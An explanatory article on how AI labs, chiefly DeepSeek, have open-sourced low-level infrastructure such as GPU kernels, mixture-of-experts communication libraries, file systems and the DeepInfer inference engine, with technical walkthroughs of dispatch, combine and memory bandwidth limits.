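# Open-sourcing the low-level infrastructure of AI labs: kernels, communication libraries and file systems

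## What is low-level AI software, and what does each piece do?

Low-level AI software is the code that sits between an AI model and the chips that train or run it. It includes the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip, the libraries that move data between chips, and the file systems that supply the chips with data and store their output. It also includes the inference engine, which schedules users' requests and runs the model to answer them. Large AI labs write much of this code themselves, and most keep at least some of it private. The Chinese lab DeepSeek has gone furthest in publishing it. DeepSeek made five releases in one week of February 2025, and in October 2026 it released DeepInfer, the inference engine behind its commercial service. An "infrastructure release" is the publication of this kind of software, as distinct from a model.

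### Chips, kernels and the cost of moving data

Labs train and run most large models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once. *How to Think About GPUs*, a chapter of the online book *How To Scale Your Model*, describes a modern AI GPU as a collection of cores that specialise in matrix multiplication, connected to a store of fast memory. Nvidia, the leading maker, calls these cores streaming multiprocessors, or SMs. Its H100 chip has 132 of them, and the newer B200, of the Blackwell generation, has 148.

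A kernel is a small program that runs one operation on the GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. According to NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, an application launches a kernel as many parallel threads, often millions, organised into blocks. The blocks run on the GPU's streaming multiprocessors (SMs). An SM that is busy copying data cannot do arithmetic for the model, so engineers who write kernels treat SMs as a limited resource.

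Every number that an SM multiplies has to arrive from memory first, and memory is slow by comparison. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers but can read only 3.35 trillion bytes a second. The ratio of the two, which *Thinking in Bandwidth* uses as its worked example, is 295: a kernel that does fewer than about 295 operations per byte leaves arithmetic units idle. Engineers call a kernel's own ratio of operations to bytes its arithmetic intensity. The "roofline" formula, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to language models, gives the best speed a kernel can reach:

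speed = min(P, B × I)

Here P is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, B is its memory bandwidth, and I is the arithmetic intensity. A kernel limited by P is compute-bound, and one limited by B × I is memory-bound.

When a GPU multiplies a matrix of 16-bit weights by the vector that represents one token (a word or a piece of a word), it uses each two-byte weight in one multiplication and one addition, which makes one operation per byte. At that ratio, the H100 would run at about 0.3% of its peak speed. If the GPU applies the same weights to 300 tokens together, each byte of weights supports 300 operations, which is enough to keep the chip busy. Much of low-level AI software exists to keep the chip busy in this way. The need for it has grown because the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold (Ma and Patterson, 2026,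 *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*).

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a workload achieves. According to MLC's *What Makes a Kernel Fast*, a B200 can sustain roughly 2,000 trillion operations a second, so a kernel that runs at 330 trillion reaches about a sixth of that speed. Whole training runs often do little better. Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, reports 21.5% utilisation for a 535-billion-parameter model that Open Athena trained on Blackwell GPUs. If better software doubled that figure, the same chips would finish the run in half the time.

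The number format also affects speed. BF16, a common format for model arithmetic, uses 16 bits per number. FP8 uses eight, which halves the data to move and raises the peak arithmetic speed on chips with FP8 circuits. But FP8 is less precise, so engineers have to choose which parts of a model can tolerate the lower precision.

### Why one model occupies many machines

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which relates a token to the tokens before it, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token by itself. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the single feed-forward network with many sub-networks called experts, and each token goes through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 256 routed experts in each MoE layer, of which each token uses eight, plus one shared expert that every token uses. Processing a token therefore involves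 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, according to a table in *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026). Newer models use an even smaller share of their experts for each token. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and 896 routed experts, of which 16 are active per token, according to vLLM (2026), the team behind a widely used open-source inference engine of the same name.

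The design saves arithmetic but not memory, because every expert has to be available in case a token is routed to it. Training takes even more memory. In the common setup that Wojdyla describes, each parameter takes 16 bytes, which hold the weight, its gradient (the correction computed at each step) and the optimizer's records. The 535-billion-parameter model therefore needs almost 8 TiB. A B200 has 185 GiB, so storing this data alone takes more than forty GPUs.

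Expert parallelism places a model's experts on different chips, so tokens have to travel to their experts, at a speed that depends on the link. NVLink connects the GPUs in one machine or rack. Beyond that, data cross a network by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card writes directly into another machine's memory. On Blackwell systems, NVLink carries 900 gigabytes a second per GPU in each direction and the RDMA card carries 100, according to *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink*, by the Nvidia engineers Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026). Open Athena's network was slower, at 50 gigabytes a second.

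### One token, one layer

*Anatomy of a high-performance EP kernel*, an engineer's walkthrough of this kind of software, uses a small example system. It has two machines with four GPUs each and sixteen experts, two on each GPU, and each token goes to two experts. We can number the GPUs 0 to 7 and the experts 0 to 15, and start with a token on GPU 0.

**Attention kernel.** To process a new token, the model first uses the attention kernel to draw information from the earlier text. The model has already computed two vectors for each earlier token, a key and a value, and the KV cache stores them so that the model doesn't have to process that text again. The kernel compares the new token with the stored keys and takes a weighted average of the values. FlashMLA is DeepSeek's published attention kernel. The cache can grow very large. In a post on long-context attention, vLLM put its size at 83.9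 GiB for a model built like DeepSeek-V3.2 and about a ninth of that for the redesigned DeepSeek-V4. For these models, vLLM's attention kernel reads the cache in BF16 during prefill and partly in FP8 during decoding, the two phases of inference.

**Router.** A small matrix multiplication turns the token's vector into sixteen scores, one per expert, and the router picks the two highest. The layer's output will be the sum of the chosen experts' outputs, each multiplied by its routing weight:

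MoE(x) = Σ pᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), over the chosen experts i

Suppose experts 3 and 13 are chosen. Nobody could have planned for this, because the choice depends on the token and changes from layer to layer.

**Dispatch.** Expert 3 is on GPU 1, in the same machine, so GPU 0 sends it a copy of the token over NVLink. Expert 13 is on GPU 6, in the other machine. In the high-throughput design, GPU 0 sends this copy across the network by RDMA to GPU 4, which holds the same position in its machine as GPU 0 does in the first, and GPU 4 forwards it to GPU 6 over NVLink. All the other GPUs send their own tokens at the same time. Most software of this kind now follows the pattern set by DeepEP, DeepSeek's communication library. DeepEP's version for small batches sends tokens in FP8 by default.

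**Expert matrix multiplication.** GPU 1 and GPU 6 now hold tokens from all over the system. Each expert multiplies its tokens by its own weight matrices, an operation called GEMM (general matrix multiplication). One expert may have received a thousand tokens and another none, so the software uses a grouped GEMM, a single kernel that runs many multiplications of different sizes. DeepGEMM is DeepSeek's library of GEMM kernels.

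In the **combine** step, the two results return to GPU 0, where the software adds them using the router's weights. They travel in BF16 because precision matters for the sum. The token then enters the next layer, where the exchange repeats.

Dispatch and combine do none of the model's arithmetic except the final sum, yet they can take up most of the training time. In models like DeepSeek-V3, whose experts span several machines, unoptimised communication can account for up to 60% of it, according to Nvidia's technical report *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). Nvidia measured matrix multiplication at about 70% of execution time for Llama-3 405B, which has no experts, and under 50% for DeepSeek-V3.

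During training, the file system supplies text to the GPUs and stores checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's state that let a run restart after a crash. By Wojdyla's accounting, the full-precision weights and optimizer records of the 535-billion-parameter model alone take up more than six terabytes. Expensive chips may sit idle while the machines write this data out. During inference, a fast file system can also hold KV caches, so a long document shared by many requests needs processing only once. DeepSeek's published file system, 3FS, does all of this.

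### Training, prefill and decoding

The same layer puts different demands on the software depending on what the lab is doing with the model. Training runs each token forward through the layers and then runs the corrections backward, which takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token. It goes on for weeks and nobody is waiting for any particular token, so throughput matters most.

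Inference has two phases, prefill and decoding. Prefill processes the prompt. All of the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the GPUs can process thousands of them together. As in the forward pass of training, the GPUs do a lot of arithmetic for each byte of weights, and the computation takes long enough that they can communicate while it runs. Decoding generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. For Alibaba's Qwen3 model, decoding moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill, according to *FengHuang* (2025), a paper on memory for AI inference.

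An inference engine can ease this by decoding for many users at once. In an example from Li and colleagues, each GPU running DeepInfer serves 64 requests, and each request contributes its next token plus three guesses at the tokens after it, for 256 tokens per step. But an MoE layer divides that batch among its experts. With DeepSeek-V3's routing, each of the 256 experts would get only eight tokens on average, far below the 300 or so that keep an H100 busy. Pooling the tokens of 64 GPUs would raise that average to 512. Spreading a model over more chips than its size requires can therefore make every chip more productive, provided communication is fast enough. Attention gains much less from pooling, since every user's KV cache is different and the GPU has to read each one separately.

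Keeping up is hard because of latency rather than bandwidth. With only a few tokens per GPU, the data would cross NVLink in less than a microsecond, yet Li and colleagues measured tens of microseconds for a round trip of dispatch and combine. Most of that time is fixed overhead, such as one GPU confirming that another's data have arrived, and the delay recurs in every MoE layer for every token of the answer. This is why communication libraries have offered separate kernels for large and small batches, and why operators often run prefill and decoding on different machines.

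### What a lab can publish

A lab can share four kinds of work: model weights, papers, low-level code and operating know-how. Weights are a model's trained parameters, and a model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model. Papers describe methods, but other engineers still have to write the code. Low-level code runs as soon as someone installs it, but only on the hardware it was written for. Operating know-how includes how to size a cluster, spread the load, notice a failing network card and tune hundreds of settings. Some of it is documented, but much of it stays with the people who run the machines.

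DeepSeek published the code for its inference engine, DeepInfer, but held back the parts that manage the KV cache and balance load because, it said, they were too closely tied to its internal systems (Riley, 2026, *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services*). It described both parts in a blog post, so outsiders have the method but not the code. Operators also have to arrange the split between prefill and decoding machines themselves. The smallest deployment that DeepSeek calls efficient has 64 GPUs for each phase, so a university with eight GPUs can read all the published code and still not get DeepSeek's costs.

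A release's licence determines what recipients may do with the code, and most infrastructure releases use a permissive one. The MIT licence lets anyone use, copy, change, redistribute and sell the code, provided they keep the copyright notice and licence text with it. Apache 2.0 grants much the same rights and adds an express patent licence from the contributors, which ends for anyone who files a patent suit over the software. It also requires anyone who distributes changed files to mark them as changed. Both licences disclaim any warranty. Neither excludes any country, competitor or purpose, or requires users to publish their improvements. In 2025 DeepSeek acknowledged that its training framework relied on PyTorch and its inference engine on vLLM, both open-source projects. vLLM's Apache licence allowed DeepSeek to keep its modified version private, which it was still doing in April of that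 year.

People disagree about how much this code matters to a lab's position. Some think releasing it is harmless, because it contains no model, builds on tools that were already open, and is soon matched by others. The vLLM team rejects the common assumption that the best inference speed needs a proprietary stack, and points to a deployment of DeepSeek-V3.2 on its open engine that gave each user up to 230 tokens a second. Others think the code helps keep a lab ahead, because it determines how much work the lab gets out of its chips. DeepSeek's announcement of DeepInfer leans towards this second view. *DeepSeek 宣布将内部推理框架 DeepInfer 开源* (杨, 2026) reports the company's position that the model sets the limit of capability, while serving it on a very large scale at reasonable cost depends on a middle layer that the public has long known little about. The vLLM result gives some support to both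 views, because the engine was free to everyone, yet the deployment ran more than four times as fast as most providers reported for the same model. Some of that gap may come from hardware, but some of it probably reflects skill in using the software.

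## Which labs have published what, and what have they kept private?

AI labs often publish kernels and communication libraries, sometimes publish a whole inference engine, and rarely publish the software that runs their own clusters. DeepSeek took twenty months to go from publishing single components to publishing its production engine.

Most of this code runs only on certain chips. Hopper is the Nvidia generation before Blackwell, and includes the H100 and the H800, a version for the Chinese market. The Ascend 950 is a recent AI chip from Huawei. The main releases by DeepSeek, Nvidia and Meta since February 2025 are:

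| Release | Date | Licence | Hardware supported | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashMLA (DeepSeek) | 24 February 2025 | MIT | Hopper | Prefill: the first version covered decoding only |
| DeepEP (DeepSeek) | 25 February 2025 | MIT | Nvidia GPUs with NVLink and RDMA | Support for other makers' chips |
| DeepGEMM (DeepSeek) | 26 February 2025 | MIT | Hopper | Some kernels for training, added in May 2025 |
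| DualPipe and EPLB (DeepSeek) | 27 February 2025 | MIT | Python code, not written for one chip | The training framework around them |
| 3FS and smallpond (DeepSeek) | 28 February 2025 | MIT | Machines with solid-state drives and an RDMA network | The code that manages KV caches |
| DeepGEMM, major update | 16 April 2026 | MIT | Hopper and Blackwell | Conversion of inputs to FP8 |
| DeepEP V2 | Before 24 April 2026 | MIT | Hopper and Blackwell | A low-latency mode that V1 had |
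| Ascend versions of DeepSeek's components | 30 September 2026 | Not given in press reports | Ascend | An inference engine |
| Run:ai (Nvidia) | 13 October 2026 | Open-source licences for the code; Nvidia's own terms for the packaged version | Clusters of Nvidia GPUs | Nvidia's enterprise support |
| DeepInfer (DeepSeek) | 20 October 2026; more Ascend code on 1 December | Apache 2.0 | Blackwell and Ascend 950 | KV-cache management, load balancing, the split between prefill and decoding |
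| TLX.ops (Meta, with AMD) | 1 December 2026 | Not given in the announcement | Hopper, Blackwell, AMD MI300X and MI350X | An engine to run the kernels |

### DeepSeek's Open Source Week

On 21 February 2025, according to TechNode, DeepSeek announced on X that it would publish five code repositories over the following week, one a day. A repository is an online folder that holds a project's code and its change history. DeepSeek (2025) called the software "humble building blocks of our online service" and said that all of it was already in production.

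DeepSeek released FlashMLA on the Monday and DeepEP on the Tuesday, describing DeepEP as the first open-source communication library for expert parallelism. DeepGEMM followed on the Wednesday, with a core of only about 300 lines of code.

Thursday's release contained three repositories. DualPipe is a schedule for training a model whose layers sit on different chips. These chips often wait for one another, so DualPipe feeds in work from both ends of the chain and lets the chips compute while data are in transit. EPLB spreads a model's experts over the GPUs so that popular experts don't overload a single chip. The third repository holds recordings of DeepSeek's runs of V3 and its reasoning model R1, so outsiders can see how far communication and computation overlapped.

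On the Friday, DeepSeek published 3FS and smallpond, a data-processing tool that runs on it. Xinhua's *DeepSeek's Open Source Week showcases commitment to open, collaborative AI ecosystem* (2025) counted five repositories over the week, which matches DeepSeek's plan, but DeepSeek released more than one on both Thursday and Friday, for a total of eight. DeepSeek's February 2026 list of its repositories shows an MIT licence for seven of them and no licence for the recordings, so people can study the recordings but have no express permission to reuse them.

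That week, DeepSeek did not release its inference engine or its training framework, the two large programs that tie these components together. Anyone who wanted to use DeepEP or DeepGEMM had to build it into their own engine or wait for a project such as vLLM to do so. DeepSeek has since published an engine, but the training framework seems to have stayed private. It was not among DeepSeek's thirty most recently updated repositories at the end of February 2026, and the company's main infrastructure releases since the release week have been kernels, communication code and inference software.

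### The decision of April 2025

A few weeks after Open Source Week, DeepSeek said it had decided against publishing its full inference engine. The engine was a heavily customised copy of an early version of vLLM and depended on internal tools, and the company had too few people to maintain a large public project.

DeepSeek promised instead to turn reusable parts of the engine into separate libraries and to share its design improvements with existing open-source projects. It also promised to share its inference work before each new model launch, so that public software could run the model well from the first day. The statement covered only the engine's code and didn't change the company's policy on releasing models.

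The later history of DeepGEMM suggests that DeepSeek largely kept to this plan. The library's change log shows that it gained kernels for DeepSeek-V3.2 in September 2025 (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, *DeepGEMM*, 2025, updated 2026). These kernels score earlier tokens to determine which ones the model attends to. The library's largest update came on 16 April 2026, eight days before DeepSeek released its V4 models (SiliconANGLE, *DeepSeek open-sources V4 large language model series*, 2026).

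### How the components changed

The first version of DeepGEMM multiplied only FP8 matrices, and only on Hopper GPUs. The library gained kernels for weight gradients, which training needs, on 14 May 2025, and Blackwell support in July. In its first weeks, it was therefore more useful for running models than for training them.

DeepGEMM's April 2026 update added support for weights in FP4, a four-bit format, and Mega MoE, a single kernel that carries out dispatch, the experts' matrix multiplications and combine. DeepSeek has therefore published most of an MoE layer, although the documentation describes the kernel only for GPUs connected by NVLink. Users of the rest of the library still have to convert their inputs to FP8 and rearrange them in memory before DeepGEMM can multiply them.

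DeepSeek completely rewrote DeepEP at about the same time. The documentation by Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, *DeepEP* (2025, updated 2026), does not date the new version, but Machine Heart's *DeepSeek Unveils Tile Kernels and DeepEP V2* places it before V4's release. Version 2 occupies fewer SMs and supports larger groups of GPUs. It also needs more buffer memory and drops a low-latency mode that moved data over RDMA without occupying any SMs. Its new functions for other kinds of parallelism are still experimental. DeepEP runs on AMD GPUs only through an experimental branch or through forks (copies of the code) that other groups maintain.

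DeepSeek open-sourced TileKernels, a collection of smaller kernels, on the same day as DeepEP V2. Some of them convert numbers to FP8 or FP4, which is part of the preparation that DeepGEMM leaves to its users. Machine Heart reports that DeepSeek used some of these kernels in its own training and inference but did not yet present them as best practice. DeepSeek endorsed the code from Open Source Week more strongly.

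DeepSeek wrote TileKernels in TileLang, an open-source language for writing kernels in Python. This choice mattered later in the year, when DeepSeek moved its components to a different make of chip.

### From Ascend components to DeepInfer

On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek published versions of its components for Huawei's Ascend chips, developed with Huawei's help, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026). The release included DeepGEMM, DeepEP, FlashMLA, TileKernels, DeepSelect (which filters data) and tools for compiling TileLang code. 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek开源昇腾基础组件* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had already open-sourced a counterpart of each component for Nvidia chips. The list does not include DeepSeek's file system, 3FS, which runs on storage machines and so has less need of a version for each AI chip.

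DeepInfer followed on 20 October. It runs only one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and supports Blackwell and Ascend 950 chips. As Riley notes, it does not support Hopper, so people who had built systems around the February 2025 components could not run the engine on the same GPUs. Two features that keep a model's outputs identical between runs work only on Nvidia hardware.

The same day, DeepSeek released deepseek-recipe, a component that converts users' requests into tokens and the model's tokens back into replies. TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026) says deepseek-recipe processes requests the same way as DeepSeek's own service. A company that hosts the model can therefore reproduce the official service's behaviour as well as its answers.

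DeepInfer leaves out three things that a large service needs:

- **KV-cache management.** This code decides which stored results to keep, where to keep them and when to reuse them.
- **Load balancing.** This code spreads work so that some machines are not overloaded while others sit idle. DeepSeek withheld it even though it had already published EPLB and an early research version of a second expert balancer, LPLB.
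- **The split between prefill and decoding.** Riley notes that, according to DeepSeek's documentation, most of the necessary work inside the engine is already done.

The missing cache code probably matters most to anyone hoping to match DeepSeek's costs. On 1 December DeepSeek published figures from two hours of its own service on Ascend chips, during which the average request had about 98,000 input tokens. Most of those tokens benefited from caching, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). An outsider running DeepInfer without an equally good cache manager would process many more tokens from scratch.

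DeepSeek released more of its production code for Ascend on the same day. TechNode lists kernels, communication, memory management and task scheduling among the parts DeepSeek released, but does not mention the cache and load-balancing code from October. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) adds that the release provides offline inference, in which a program passes a batch of prompts directly to the engine. A public service also needs a server to accept requests as they arrive.

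In its October announcement, DeepSeek referred to "fully open-sourced models, operator libraries, and inference frameworks", as quoted in Global Times' *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption* (2026). "Fully" is an overstatement, given the three omissions. Still, DeepSeek went well beyond its April 2025 position. It published the engine itself and said it would add inference code for future models to the same project, which commits it to the kind of maintenance it had earlier said it could not take on.

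### Nvidia and Meta

Nvidia has open-sourced software for managing whole clusters, which DeepSeek has kept mostly private. In October 2026 it published the full source code of Run:ai, which divides a cluster's GPUs among users and jobs (NVIDIA, 2026). Run:ai works with Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across many machines. Customers can use the whole platform or any of four parts separately. One part assigns jobs to GPUs, another lets several jobs share a single GPU, a third manages each department's quota, and the last gives different kinds of work a common format. Eight companies, including the cloud providers Crusoe and Nebius, are building the platform into their own products.

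Run:ai's source code is covered by open-source licences, but anyone who downloads Nvidia's ready-made package has to accept the company's own software agreement and product terms. The package is free and comes without enterprise support. A user who wants to use the platform under the open-source licences alone can build it from source, which takes some extra work.

Run:ai decides which jobs get which GPUs, while the DeepSeek code missing from DeepInfer manages work inside one very large service, so Run:ai does not replace all of it. Grove, a related open-source project from Nvidia, comes closer because it coordinates inference services with several parts, such as prefill and decoding machines.

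Meta's recent release is at a much lower level, that of kernels. *TLX.ops* (Simpson, 2026) presents a library that Meta and AMD engineers built for matrix multiplication, attention, MoE layers and other common operations. Its kernels run on Nvidia and AMD GPUs, and the matrix kernels demonstrated in the post are up to 1.4 times as fast as the chip makers' own libraries. Meta tests the library against lists of matrix sizes from real workloads, so outsiders also learn something about the jobs the company considers important.

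The engineers wrote TLX.ops partly for AI agents. They keep the code's structure consistent so that agents can understand and change its kernels and write new ones. As agents improve, such a library may be more useful to outsiders as a set of good examples than for the particular kernels it contains.

### OpenAI, Google and other developers

Meta built TLX.ops on its own version of Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels that OpenAI released under the MIT licence in 2021. Triton made kernels much easier to write, and engineers at many companies use it. But releasing the language disclosed little about the kernels OpenAI has written in it. OpenAI published more in August 2025, when it released its open-weight gpt-oss models with example code for running them. It described the simplest version of the code as educational and also supplied a faster one in Triton. Both versions are for running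 the open models, not OpenAI's commercial service.

Google has published JAX, a framework for numerical computing and machine learning that individual researchers use, under the open-source Apache licence since 2018. According to its 2023 report on the first Gemini models, Google trained them with JAX and Pathways, a system that coordinates work across thousands of chips. Google described Pathways in a 2022 research paper and made it available to cloud customers in 2025.

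Anthropic published something much smaller in January 2026, a test it had used to hire performance engineers. Candidates had to speed up a program on a simulated chip. The test gives outsiders a sense of the skills the job requires, but it does not include code for serving Claude.

Microsoft released DeepSpeed, a library for training large models, in 2020. It reduces the memory each GPU needs by dividing the model's weights, gradients and optimizer states among GPUs. DeepSpeed is now a project of the PyTorch Foundation, which also hosts vLLM.

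Several Chinese companies have open-sourced software from their own services. Mooncake, the serving platform behind Moonshot's Kimi chatbot, is the most useful comparison with DeepInfer. It separates prefill from decoding and shares the KV cache across the whole cluster. From late 2024, Moonshot and its partners published the parts of Mooncake that store caches and move them between machines, under the Apache licence. DeepSeek later published only a description of its work in this area.

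Alibaba has published RTP-LLM, an inference engine used in its shopping services, so DeepSeek was not the first large company to open-source a production engine. ByteDance's Flux library lets GPUs communicate while they multiply matrices. Perplexity, an AI search company, released its own communication kernels for MoE models in 2025, shortly after DeepEP.

### Which layers labs share

Companies share kernels and communication libraries more often than other layers. Each does one well-defined job, and other engineers can use it without copying the rest of a lab's system. Frameworks and programming languages are also widely available, partly because a lab gains when new employees and outside researchers already know its tools.

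Labs publish complete engines less often. An engine from a lab's own service is designed for that lab's models, chips and traffic. DeepInfer, for example, supports only one model. Most outsiders use a general engine such as vLLM, which has to support many models and so can't use shortcuts that depend on one lab's setup.

Labs share the least about cluster-level software, which divides work among thousands of chips. Mooncake and Run:ai are exceptions, but Run:ai is a general product for many customers, and the Mooncake components that Moonshot published fit into other engines. DeepSeek has twice said that it withheld code partly because the code was closely tied to its internal systems. That is plausible, because such code would need a lot of work before anyone else could run it. The code also has a large effect on the cost of a service, so competitors may most want the parts that are hardest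 to publish.

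## How does a communication library for mixture-of-experts models work?

Programmers can plan most exchanges between GPUs in advance because their sizes stay the same at every step. Dispatch and combine are harder to plan because their sizes depend on the router's choices. The first version of DeepEP handled this with one method for the large batches of training and prefill and another for the small batches of decoding.

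### Dispatching a large batch

In the earlier two-machine system, GPUs 0 to 3 are in one machine and GPUs 4 to 7 are in the other. This time, a token on GPU 0 needs experts 12 and 15, which are on GPUs 6 and 7.

The high-throughput path starts with an exchange of token counts, because the software needs the number of incoming tokens to reserve the right amount of memory on each GPU. Suppose GPU 0 has two tokens for GPU 6, GPU 1 has one, GPU 2 has none, GPU 3 has three, and the GPUs in the second machine have none. GPU 6 then needs room for six tokens. Each sender's tokens begin at the position given by the sum of the counts before it, which is 0 for GPU 0, 2 for GPU 1, and 3 for both GPU 2 and GPU 3.

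*Anatomy of a high-performance EP kernel* explains that the counts are only a few integers per GPU, and that with a large batch the GPUs have other work to do in the meantime. But the CPU has to wait for the total before it can allocate the memory. According to the version 1 documentation of *DeepEP*, this wait generally prevents engineers from using a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of kernels that a GPU can replay without the CPU launching each one.

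The token itself then crosses the network only once, into a queue on GPU 4, which copies it to GPUs 6 and 7. Sending a separate copy for each expert would double the traffic on the slower link.

DeepEP also groups tokens into larger network transfers, because the time a small transfer takes depends little on its size. *Demystifying NVSHMEM* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2026) showed this on Nvidia B200 GPUs, where writing 512 bytes to a GPU in another machine took 20.4 microseconds and writing 128 times as much took 22.1.

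All this copying occupies SMs. Ma and colleagues found that in version 1, a pair of SMs forms a channel that handles one slice of the batch. One SM sends tokens to the network and collects those that arrive over NVLink, while the other forwards tokens from the network to NVLink. The tokens arrive on GPU 6 in order of sender, so the training or inference software usually has to regroup them by expert before the matrix multiplication.

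DeepSeek designed the V3 model to suit this scheme. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that on DeepSeek's H800 machines, NVLink achieved about 160 gigabytes a second and each network card about 40. If sending one copy of a token to one machine takes time t, sending a token to eight experts on eight different machines takes 8t. Experts chosen at random across eight machines would fall on 5.3 of them on average. V3's router may choose experts on at most four machines, which limits the time to 4t but also restricts which experts it can combine.

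### Combining the results

Combine sends the experts' outputs back along the same route. It needs no exchange of counts because dispatch has already recorded where every token came from. GPUs 6 and 7 send their experts' outputs to GPU 4 over NVLink. GPU 4 adds the two vectors and returns the sum to GPU 0, which adds it to any results from its own machine. The network again carries one vector per machine instead of one per expert. The software has to multiply each output by its routing weight before GPU 4 adds them, because GPU 0 receives only their sum.

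### Sending a small batch without asking first

During decoding, a GPU may have fewer than a hundred tokens to send and little other work to do while it waits. An exchange of counts would then take up a large share of the layer's time. DeepEP's low-latency path avoids it by reserving a fixed region of memory on each receiving GPU for every combination of sender and expert. *Anatomy of a high-performance EP kernel* gives the address to which a sender writes:

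address = base + (e × R + r) × chunk + slot

Here e is the expert's index on the receiving GPU, R is the number of GPUs, r is the sender's index, and chunk is the space reserved for one sender. Each sender can compute the address itself and write immediately. It then writes the number of tokens it sent, and the arrival of this count also signals that the data are complete.

Most of the reserved memory stays empty. With V3's 256 experts and a limit of 128 tokens per sender, each GPU needs 32,768 slots, or about 0.23 GB in FP8. If the load is even, only 1,024 slots fill in each step. For a training batch of several thousand tokens, the same method would need many gigabytes.

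The low-latency path in version 1 sends each token directly to its experts' GPUs. The transfer uses no SMs while the data cross the network, so a program can start it, run a second batch on the SMs, and collect the tokens later. DeepSeek measured this path on H800 GPUs with 128 tokens per GPU. Dispatch took 77 microseconds across eight GPUs and 194 across 256, while combine took 114 and 360 microseconds, respectively.

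These delays limit how fast a model can answer. Zhao and colleagues worked through an ideal case in which each GPU holds one expert and processes 32 tokens at a time. Every token goes to eight routed experts and the shared one, and each of its roughly 7,000 values takes one byte on the way out and two on the way back:

(1 + 2) × 32 × 9 × 7,000 bytes ÷ 50 GB/s ≈ 121 microseconds

When two batches alternate, each layer takes 242 microseconds and V3's 61 layers take 14.8 milliseconds, so each user could get at most about 67 tokens a second. If every transfer ran over NVLink at 900 gigabytes a second, the limit would be about 1,200 tokens a second. Both estimates ignore real overheads and assume that communication, rather than computation, limits speed.

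### Why GPUs control the network card

Software for GPU clusters usually relies on collective operations, which are standard exchanges of data among all the GPUs in a group. Nvidia's NCCL library provides these operations, and the CPU traditionally starts each one. They work well for large blocks of data whose sizes are known in advance, but a DeepSeek-V3 token in FP8 is only about 7 kilobytes and may go to any GPU in the group.

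To use collectives for dispatch, an engineer can first pack the tokens into one block per destination, but packing occupies SMs and delays the first transfer. Sending the tokens one by one avoids that delay but creates up to 7 million messages a second for each GPU on a 400-gigabit network, according to Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *UEP*. In their tests on Amazon's cloud, their own token-by-token system was faster than both NCCL and a library that packs tokens, and packing added more overhead as the number of tokens grew.

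Usually, a GPU notifies a CPU thread each time data are ready, and the CPU thread writes a description of the transfer and signals the network card to begin. Going through the CPU delays every message, and a single thread can easily fall behind. With GPU-initiated networking, the GPU's own threads do this work, and many can do it at once. Some can also start sending the first tokens while others are still preparing the rest.

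DeepEP's early history gives some evidence that CPU control slowed it down. TechNode's *DeepSeek credits Tencent for major performance boost in open source framework DeepEP* (2025) reports that in spring 2025, Tencent engineers traced version 1's main bottlenecks to delays in CPU control and underused network cards. Their changes made DeepEP 30% faster on InfiniBand, a type of network built for RDMA, and 100% faster on RoCE, which runs RDMA over Ethernet. These figures combine both fixes, so CPU control explains only part of the gain.

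The CPU can still send commands to the network card if the software is good enough. In UEP, the GPU decides where each token goes and writes a 16-byte command, and up to four CPU threads per GPU pass the commands on. Mao and colleagues found that UEP on AMD GPUs and Broadcom network cards performed about as well as DeepEP on Nvidia hardware. Much of the advantage over collectives therefore seems to come from handling tokens individually as soon as they are ready. Direct GPU control makes this easier, but it ties the software to particular combinations of GPU and network card. For example, DeepEP's official version could not run on Amazon's cloud network when Mao and colleagues wrote their paper.

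DeepEP version 1 got its GPU-initiated networking from NVSHMEM, an Nvidia library that lets code on one GPU write into another's memory. Nvidia has since added the same ability to NCCL. In *GPU-Initiated Networking for NCCL*, Hamidouche, Bachan and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to run it. One is a direct path from GPU to network card, which needs recent Nvidia cards. The other is a slower path through the CPU, for other RDMA hardware. They adapted DeepEP to NCCL as a test, and Ma and colleagues summarise the result as typically within 1–2% of the NVSHMEM version. DeepEP version 2 uses NCCL by default.

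The change has therefore probably improved convenience more than speed. With the older interface, operators had to specify which network card served which GPU, as *NCCL EP* (2026) explains of a related library. NCCL detects the layout automatically.

### How long a large exchange takes

DeepSeek tested version 2 with 8,192 tokens per GPU, each a vector of 7,168 numbers and each going to eight experts. If DeepEP sent a separate copy for every expert, dispatch in FP8 would move

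8,192 × 7,168 × 8 × 1 byte ≈ 0.47 GB

from each GPU in each MoE layer. Combine uses BF16, so it would move twice as much, 0.94 GB. The table divides these amounts by the bandwidths in the documentation for *DeepEP*.

| Test system | SMs used | Dispatch | Combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 Hopper GPUs in two machines | 12 | 5.2 ms at 90 GB/s | 11.6 ms at 81 GB/s |
| 32 Hopper GPUs in four machines | 6 | 7.7 ms at 61 GB/s | 15.4 ms at 61 GB/s |
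| 16 Blackwell GPUs in two machines | 12 | 5.2 ms at 90 GB/s | 10.3 ms at 91 GB/s |
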